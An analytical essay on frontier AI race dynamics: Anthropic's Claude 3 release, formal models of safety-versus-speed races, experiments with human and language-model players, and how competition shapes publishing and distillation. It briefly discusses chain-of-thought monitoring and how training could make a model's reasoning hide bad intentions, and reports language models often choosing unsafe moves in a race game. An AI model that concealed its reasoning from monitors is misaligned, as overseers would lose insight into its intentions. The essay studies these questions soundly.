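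Even if Anthropic made the promise in Moskovitz's words, it could still argue that Claude 3 didn't break it. Opus's lead over GPT-4 on Epoch's index was too small to distinguish from a tie, so one can deny that it advanced the frontier "meaningfully". But this defence is awkward because Anthropic was telling customers in its marketing that it led the frontier.

After the launch, people asked Anthropic whether it had ever made the commitment and whether it still applied. Anthropic gave no clear answer, but its later statements leave little doubt about its current policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints Amodei's October 2026 reply to criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei wrote that the race to the top had always been the strategy and that its forces were "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier, a lesson he had "learned repeatedly". He also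 accepted that the company could have better handled its comment that "you can't do safety from second place", to which Calvin had objected.

Most likely, Amodei left several people with the impression that Anthropic would avoid releasing the best model, and the company later gave up whatever restraint it had intended without announcing the change. The evidence doesn't show whether he meant it as a promise. Investors and recruits who relied on it had nothing in writing, and its supposed terms, such as "meaningfully", were too vague to enforce.

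### Whether releasing Claude 3 did harm

A company can break a promise without making the world more dangerous, so whether the release did harm is a separate question. Critics said that Claude 3 was bad for "race dynamics". They worried that OpenAI would respond by releasing its next model sooner, and that some aspect of safety would suffer.

Suppose OpenAI brought its next launch forward by three months. The time has to come from somewhere:

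- **Training.** OpenAI would be reluctant to cut this, because the new model has to beat Claude 3.
- **Safety testing.** The company can shorten this without making the model look weaker on launch day.
- **Product work.** It can also release with fewer features or less testing by users.

Defenders of the release accepted that OpenAI might test its next model less, but thought this would do little harm in 2024 because that model was unlikely to be catastrophically dangerous however little OpenAI tested it. The greater risk was that short testing periods would become normal and remain so when models were much more dangerous. Defenders also thought an embarrassing launch might lead a company to test its next model more thoroughly. Microsoft, for example, launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and quickly restricted it after it threatened some users and declared its love to others.

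The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the May launch date. This fits the worry about testing, but it doesn't support the claim that Claude 3 was responsible, because the report gives no sign that Anthropic had anything to do with the date.

Bard's announcement came 68 days after ChatGPT's release, o3-mini came 11 days after R1, and GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3. These intervals leave little time to design and train a frontier model from scratch. A rival that responds in weeks can only finish or launch what it already has, so most of the time it saves will come from the last stages of development, which include safety testing.

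OpenAI could also have moved staff and computing power from safety research to capabilities. Defenders of Claude 3's release thought this unlikely, because safety and capabilities researchers have different skills and because the public would have heard about it. The second reason was too optimistic. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but the public learned that the team was struggling to get enough only when its co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. His complaints covered years of tension at the company, so they aren't evidence that Claude 3's release caused the shortage.

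The strongest argument in favour of releasing Claude 3 was that it took resources from a less careful company. An investor who thinks OpenAI alone will have the best model can expect high prices and large profits. If several companies have models of similar quality, competition will lower those profits, and investors may divide their money among the companies or invest less.

A second company's success might take market share from its rivals, but it can also convince investors that the whole industry is worth backing. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, seven months after Anthropic released Claude 3, so it still had willing investors. It's unclear how much OpenAI would have raised without Anthropic.

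The direct harm from Claude 3 was probably small. The model was barely ahead of GPT-4, OpenAI released a better model within weeks, and nobody has documented a change in OpenAI's plans. This judgement applies only to that release, not to Anthropic's decision to compete at all.

### One competitor among several

Defenders of Claude 3 also argued that Google and OpenAI were already racing, so Anthropic could add little. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose each rival overtakes the current leader at random times, on average once every 24 weeks if it were the only rival. With n rivals, the leader can expect to stay in front for

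24 / n weeks.

| Rivals already racing | Expected lead | Expected lead with one more rival | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 6 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 1.2 weeks |

The fifth rival shortens the leader's lead much less than the second rival does, so the reply is somewhat persuasive in a crowded field. It was weaker in March 2024, when Claude 3 ended GPT-4's long lead, because a company has more effect when it joins two serious competitors than when it joins five.

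The model also treats all rivals as equal, but a newcomer that often has the best AI model puts more pressure on the others than one that trails them by six months. If Anthropic is right that its position at the frontier gives it unusual influence over safety practice, it can hardly claim that this position barely affects how fast rivals work.

Another problem is that every company can use this argument. Going from one rival to five cuts the leader's expected lead from 24 weeks to under five. Each newcomer after the first few can say that it made little difference, but the companies together have removed most of the time the leader might have spent on testing.

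Another competitor may also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because one more company has to accept it. In 2024, defenders of building a frontier model could answer that no such agreement was likely. That answer is weaker now that Amodei wants the leading companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. However, Anthropic might help to bring about an agreement, so its presence could make one either easier or harder to reach.

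### What the industry's steady progress can show

A steady rate of improvement across frontier models does not necessarily mean that no single company affects that rate. Defenders sometimes point out that the models keep improving at much the same rate whoever releases them. On 5 February 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, and Transformer's *Going in blind* judged both to be "squarely on the trend".

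A steady trend does rule out very large effects. No release since April 2024 has doubled the pace of the whole field for long, or Epoch's index would show it. But the index is too imprecise to detect the effects that people actually argue about. At 14.5 points a year, bringing a launch forward by three weeks raises the frontier on that date by

14.5 × 3 / 52 ≈ 0.8 points,

which is too little to show up against the uncertainty in a single model's score.

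The trend also includes any effect competition has already had. Developers react to one another constantly, and if that effect is steady, the trend line would still be straight. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone 10% faster, the line is 10% steeper, but nobody can observe what it would have been without Anthropic. A single shock could also bring all later models forward by a month without changing the slope.

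Breaks in the trend are only a little more informative. Epoch's index has one clear break, in April 2024, a month after Anthropic released Claude 3. The shift to reinforcement learning is a better explanation for the break than that release, and the money that followed ChatGPT was reaching new models at about the same time.

Internal schedules would be much better evidence. If a company recorded its planned launch date and testing period both before and after a rival's release, the difference would show what the release changed and which stage was shortened. OpenAI presumably has such records for GPT-5.2, and they could establish whether the code red brought the launch forward.

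## Mathematical models of the race, and experiments that test them

No company has published such records, so economists and AI researchers have instead built models in which they specify what each developer wants and work out how it would behave. These models can show how far the case for entering or leading the race depends on a particular assumption, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is, because the researchers have to assume a level of danger.

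### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later papers on AI races usually cite. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

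Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its AI then works with about that probability. It accepts defeat if

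s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is Δ / e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. The paper gives this formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

The lead here is an amount of capability, not of time, and the units make full safety cost exactly 1. With a lead of 0.2, a team could pay for a fifth of full safety and still draw level with a rival that took no precautions. If e is 0.5, the leader's safety is

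0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4,

so the chance of disaster is 60%. Now suppose a new competitor enters only 0.05 behind the leader. Safety falls to 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The newcomer never wins, and its own AI never harms anyone. It does the damage by being close.

A newcomer that overtakes the old leader doesn't necessarily make the winner safer. With a lead of 0.1, even a careful newcomer can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 without losing to a less careful runner-up. The winner is safer than it would have been without the newcomer only if the newcomer leads by more than 0.2. The model therefore supports leading by a wide margin, but not by the few weeks that have lately been typical.

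Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but in their derivation the runner-up's e determines how far the leader must cut safety. A newcomer in second place with an e of 0.125 or less would leave the leader's safety at 0.4, because it would rather lose than cut its own precautions enough to win. Enmity covers only dislike of a rival's success, since the risk that a rival's AI will go wrong is already included in the chance of disaster. A developer that competes because it expects others to be careless can therefore have a low e. One that competes to keep AI from an authoritarian state has a high e, and if it is in second place, it pushes the leader to cut safety.

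The result depends on the assumptions that safety directly reduces capability and that somebody wins the race permanently. If a safety method also makes the product better or cheaper, as Constitutional AI did, the leader can adopt it without giving up any of its lead. And if the lead keeps changing hands, as it has since 2024, the model applies at most to the final stage of the race.

### More teams and more information

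Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less about one another. In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Capabilities vary randomly between 0 and μ, so a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also costs the team ε in the cases it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

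s × e / μ = 1 / n, or s = μ / (e × n).

Adding teams makes the race less safe, because each team has less to lose by cutting safety. The race is safer when μ is high, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows results from the paper's formulas for three levels of knowledge, with μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
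|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is more likely when teams know only their own capability or when everything is public depends on μ and e. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that know only their own capability have a 33% chance of disaster, compared with 42% when everything is public. Adding teams can reduce the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

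In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which methods would work. Companies in 2026 know much more, because they can compare published scores within days of a release and only unreleased models remain partly hidden. Their model implies that a strong release can do harm even if no rival learns a method from it, because it shows everyone how close the race is.

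That conclusion depends on teams choosing their safety level once, without a chance to respond to one another. A team that learns it is close behind can only cut safety, since it can't offer to slow down if the leader does.

### When two companies can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the better of the firms' two AI models is below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm is pacing when its model stays at the threshold, advancing at speed g.

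A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Both firms start exactly at the threshold.

If both race instead of pacing, each one's capability grows faster by 1 − g. Part of the benefit cancels out, because the rival also improves, so profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β). In exchange, the firms accept the hazard λ. Racing together is better for both of them only if

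λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its rival keeps improving either way, so nothing cancels, and the firm loses the full (1 − g)α. If it expects its rival to race forever, it will race too unless

λ > (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these two limits are 0.5 and 1. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy.

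| Hazard rate above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Perpetual racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Perpetual racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

No hazard rate rules out both. Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. The same limits then apply to an average they call the effective hazard.

In the middle range, two companies can be stuck in a race that both want to leave, and a careful one can't end it by stopping alone. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, which is how fast the firms lose interest in later profits, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of current profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. But a firm with a small lead that waits for a rival who never slows down gets only 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing. The same two companies could pace indefinitely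 if each expected the other to.

Faster safety progress, more patient firms and a higher hazard all make pacing easier to sustain. If rivals underestimate the danger to their own profits, a careful developer that gives them good evidence of it could move the industry from the top row of the table to the middle one. This extends Fudenberg and Koh's result, which assumes that firms know the hazard.

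Pacing is much less attractive for a company that wants to keep its lead. In the equilibrium constructed for the model, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader doesn't wait, because a pause would have to last too long and the existing models would remain dangerous throughout. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to reach early, and the leader gives up the most under it.

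Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their models. Suppose a rival can see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a delay of L. A firm that promises to pace can race secretly for that long, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can't win back. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing lasts only if the delay is no more than about 0.61 units of time, which would let a cheat build a lead of about 0.3. Pacing fails however short the delay in the lowest range of hazards, but can last even with a long delay in the highest.

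Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as the kind of embedded evaluator that could shorten the delay. They reach nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion about information because companies in their model can watch a rival continuously and hold back for as long as it does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company makes a single decision, and knowing that a rival is close makes it cut corners. Companies that release models every few weeks and react to each other's announcements look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, at least until one of them thinks it is about to win permanently.

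The most questionable assumption is that safety advances at speed g whatever the firms do. Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models. If so, a pause would slow the threshold as well as the frontier, and pacing would be worth less. The assumption is reasonable if most safety research can use models a few months old. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' own lost profits as the harm from a disaster, and they point out that firms would pace more readily if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

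The model doesn't include a third firm, so it gives no direct result about entry. But the grim version of the bargain, in which any departure from pacing sets off a permanent race, becomes more fragile with each additional company that could depart.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the separate forces behind racing. He models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. A lab's odds of winning are better the earlier it reaches the second AI, and a one-year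 lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, which reduces the total hazard. Gan asks how large that reduction has to be before a lab accepts another month of delay. The answer has three parts:

1. **Discounting.** Profits are worth less if they come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a month's delay costs 0.25%, so a lab that considered nothing else would want the hazard to fall by at least that much.
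2. **Shared hazard.** Each lab's research adds a third of the total hazard, but a catastrophe would hit all three labs. A lab that thinks only of itself ignores the benefit to the other two, so it asks for three times as large a reduction. This adds 0.50%.
3. **The contest.** A month's delay also worsens the lab's odds of winning the prize. This adds 7.5%.

The total is about 8.3% a month. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, only the discounting would remain, because one of them wins the prize either way. They would then accept a month's delay for 0.25%, about one thirty-third as much.

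The next table shows how this affects the race. The length of the period in the third row comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and Gan reports the other figures.

| Forces at work | Reduction needed per month | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Discounting and shared hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
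| Discounting and contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| All three (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The contest adds less when the shared hazard is absent, because a lab that counts its own hazard in full weighs every gain from speed against three times as much danger. The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% therefore depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, and removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average drops to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

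These percentages depend on an assumption about how labs use their computing power. Gan has no data on how strongly arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning, so he assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the strength of the contest to the value that produces that figure. The contest's share of the monthly figure is large because it includes everything that discounting and shared hazard don't explain. Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely determines this share.

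The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than estimates from data. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. If the risk is below about 11.8%, the labs don't race as fast as he assumes, however strong the contest. He argues, though, that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than the risk in general.

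The qualitative result is more robust and holds for almost any numbers, provided that delay reduces danger. A lab that bears a third of the danger it creates but keeps its head start will go faster than the labs together would choose to. In Gan's model, delay reduces danger because safety researchers keep learning while capability work slows. Without that learning, a delay would only mean more months spent with dangerous models, and labs would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule. Gan's result, like Fudenberg and Koh's, depends on safety research advancing without faster progress in capabilities.

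### What Gan's figures imply for a careful lab

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A fifth lab makes no difference, because with four, each lab already devotes as much computing power to research as it can. In the entry calculation, the increase from two labs to three would count as an acceleration risk of 22 percentage points, far more than the illustrative benefits of entry could outweigh.

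These figures assume that the total hazard at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs. Gan also models the case where each new lab adds a fixed hazard. Labs may then do less research as their number grows, but in each case he calculates, the total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

A careful lab might enter the race and then hold back. Gan calculates what happens if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule. The other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large improvement for one company to make, though about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. The 57% risk is also slightly higher than the 53% expected if the third lab had never entered.

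The labs in Gan's model are identical, however, and this matters more for a company like Anthropic than any of his numbers. No lab knows more about safety than another, publishes a technique that others adopt, or persuades a government to impose a common rule. The model leaves out the benefits that a careful developer claims to bring, so it can be used to estimate the downside of entry but not to compare it with those benefits.

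The same limitation affects Gan's conclusion about the White House accord. The accord calls for audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before, and in the model the race doesn't slow. This follows almost directly from the set-up. The result on safety effort is more informative. If audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would use the added protection to race harder, raising research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if the same safety effort were combined with a common rule on speed.

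A drop from 75% to 54% is still worth having, and Gan doesn't dispute that. He also doesn't assess whether the accord's audits would work. His model leaves out customers, recruits and reporters, so a lab in it gains nothing from a good audit except a lower hazard. If these people reward safety, the accord could help more than he calculates.

Another result is that sharing capability research could slow the race, contrary to the usual worry. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would face the full hazard that its own research added to the common frontier, so the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan describes this as an ideal that real releases don't meet. Companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals read what they publish. A developer that publishes alone gets none of this benefit, because its rivals can still pull ahead.

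### More companies and a fixed budget

According to Gan's summary, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh add that the firms in the paper's model decide once and for all, as Armstrong's teams do.

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose n firms share a total budget of 1, and X is the part they spend on speed. A firm that spends x on speed wins with probability x / X, and the resulting AI is safe with probability 1 − X. The firm's expected payoff is

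(x / X) × (1 − X).

It gains nothing from further spending on speed when x = X(1 − X). If all firms behave alike, each spends x = X / n, which gives

1 − X = 1 / n.

With two firms, half of the budget goes to safety; with three, a third does, and with five, a fifth. Each firm gets all the benefit of its own speed but shares the benefit of its safety spending with everyone, so the share spent on safety falls as firms become smaller and more numerous.

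The conclusion that more labs mean more risk depends in large part on the assumption of a fixed budget, which fits a field in which companies compete for the same researchers and chips. But if a newcomer attracts money that would otherwise have gone outside the industry and spends a good part of it on safety, the total safety budget can grow even as safety's share of the industry's spending falls. It's unclear how much of Anthropic's money was new to the industry. In Gan's model, each lab brings its own computing power and more labs still mean more risk, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the fixed budget alone.

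### People playing the race

All these models assume that developers calculate well and care only about the payoffs in the equations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a similar position. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired each with an anonymous competitor. The two played companies in a technological race, and in every round each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

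A Safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round:

| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that were level split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

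Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people with a taste for gambling to behave differently from cautious ones. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds in both of the higher-risk groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

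The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of rounds. But the researchers added this group after seeing how the first participants had behaved. It was also 69% South African, compared with 23% and 43% for the other two groups. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

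The payoffs may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round game against a rival that always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright, and even at the 90% maximum, the risk of a setback is only 10% and the expected payoff is about 99 points. The prize is so large that a little risk nearly always looks worthwhile, and this also makes racing attractive in Gan's model.

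The paper's title states its finding much more firmly than the evidence supports. The finding comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.11) in another that left out the player's first move. In two simpler versions, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but neither estimate was significant at the 5% level.

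The evidence that players copied each other is better. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Some of this difference may only reflect pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe throughout. In the preregistered regression, which allows for such differences between pairs, the ratio was 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

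If the effect of falling behind is real, it is an argument against leading, because a company that pulls ahead gives its rivals a reason to cut safety. Copying matters more for a careful developer that isn't in front, because a rival that answers Unsafe with Unsafe will also answer Safe with Safe more often, whether or not the careful developer is ahead.

Neither point easily applies to real companies. Everyone in the experiment had a competitor, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, or that fewer competitors would have reduced them. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas the formal models are mostly about disasters that hurt everyone. Players might respond quite differently if they feared that a rival's recklessness would ruin them both.

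Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. They report that it reproduces the pattern in their data, but it does so only with a great deal of random behaviour. When selection strongly favours the highest-earning strategies, nearly everyone in the model plays Unsafe at the two lower risk levels, and only about 2% do at the highest. Real participants' behaviour hardly changed between the 60% and 90% risk levels.

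### Language models playing the race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. They collected 60 records of a player's moves in two-player races from each model and compared them with 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often each population chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

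| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The models all faced the same rules and payoffs, so incentives alone don't explain why they played differently. Formal models of the race usually leave out such differences, because every developer in them has the same payoffs and so acts the same way.

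People also varied much more from one another than any one language model did from game to game. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the humans. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's play depended more on the gap between the two companies, while the play of two of the Gemini models depended most on the stated level of risk.

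A language model may also make a sensible-looking move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the next state of the race in only 22% of cases and the expected payoff in 17%. When they showed it a card with the payoffs already calculated, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Retelling the game as a different story then changed how the model played if P stood for Safe, but not if Q did. Larger models may understand the game much better, but tests on Qwen2.5-7B can't show whether they do.

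In races with three to five players, the effect of falling behind on GPT-5-nano depended on the prompt. At first, it chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), as expected if falling behind leads to risk-taking. When Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position. Adding more players had no consistent effect on the models' choices, so these games neither support nor contradict the formal results on the number of competitors.

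The result most relevant to a developer deciding whether to enter the race is how much one sentence about the executive changed GPT-5-nano's behavior. If companies respond similarly, the character of whoever runs the leading developer could matter as much as the size of the lead, and the replacement argument depends on something like that being true. But following a prompt requires no sacrifice, while a real executive who wants to be careful has to keep choosing the slower option as investors, staff and customers watch a rival catch up.

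## What competition does to publishing

AI developers control much of what their rivals know about them, because they decide which methods, test results and dangers to publish. Most theoretical models of the race treat this knowledge as fixed. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone could use it. The companies now at the frontier still publish a good deal about safety, but very little about how they build their models.

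### Why a company would publish at all

A company that publishes a method saves its rivals the work of finding it, so it needs a reason to publish. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual ones. Good papers attract recruits, investors and customers. Once an idea is public, no competitor can patent it. A widely used tool can become a standard, which brings its maker free testing and new employees who already know it. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, studied or built on BERT models.

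Publishing can also hurt a competitor. A company that earns its money from advertising or cloud computing can give a model away and lower the price that a rival who depends on selling models can charge.

Developers keep their work secret mainly because rivals may copy it, criminals may misuse it, and somebody may sue. A developer that lists its training data gives evidence to any author who suspects copyright infringement. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit by authors. A frank account of a model's risks could similarly help a customer sue if the model later harms them.

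Companies were more secretive than universities well before ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 94 NeurIPS papers, up to 2021, that presented new models. They estimated that all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and all-industry teams about 49%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the race between frontier developers added to an existing difference.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

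In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it maliciously. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a publicity stunt. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements to different beliefs about how dangerous the research is, whether withholding it helps if another group will soon publish the same thing, and when much more dangerous systems will arrive. They also warn that without agreed procedures, a lab could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself.

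OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. That decision fits fairly well with its stated reason for holding the model back. The next year, it published a paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the mix of training data and the computing power used.

In March 2023 OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) without details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It said it planned to share more with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these two concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition.

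Withholding details of GPT-4 for safety could mean keeping them from people who would misuse the model or from other developers. Someone who wants to write malware with GPT-4 gains almost nothing from knowing how many parameters it has. Another developer could gain a lot, and if they are careless, OpenAI's silence might make the world safer by slowing that developer down. But keeping rivals behind also serves OpenAI's commercial interest. The same overlap appears in Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic, since a roadmap that helps others go faster also helps them compete.

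### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Distillation lets rivals learn from a model even if its maker publishes nothing about it. In the original form, a "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. For each token in a text, the student tries to minimise

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. This teaches the student more than a correct answer would, because it also learns which alternatives the teacher considered nearly as good.

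A rival that uses a closed model through an API usually sees only the text, but it can still fine-tune its own model to reproduce that text. The closed model's developer loses the most when the text includes the model's reasoning. On a mathematics problem, for example, the rival's model can then imitate not only the answer but also the steps, checks and abandoned attempts that the closed model learned through expensive reinforcement learning.

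When DeepSeek released R1, it reported that, at least for a small model, training on a stronger model's outputs worked better than repeating the stronger model's training. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba, much smaller than R1, on about 800,000 examples generated largely with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47%.

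When OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it showed users only a summary of the long chain of thought the model writes before it answers. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison quotes the factors OpenAI weighed: user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

According to the monitoring argument, a model's private reasoning may reveal bad intentions, but only if the developer has not trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. OpenAI therefore left the reasoning unpolished and didn't want to show it to the public. This is a sensible reason to keep raw reasoning out of a consumer product, but a weaker one for withholding it from business customers, who pay for the reasoning and might want to check it. Willison takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't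 want other companies to train on the reasoning. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, confirmed this in January 2025, saying that showing the whole chain would lead to competitive distillation.

OpenAI responded to R1 by showing users more of its models' reasoning but still withheld the raw text, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Google and Anthropic let users read their models' reasoning in early 2025 but switched to summaries that May.

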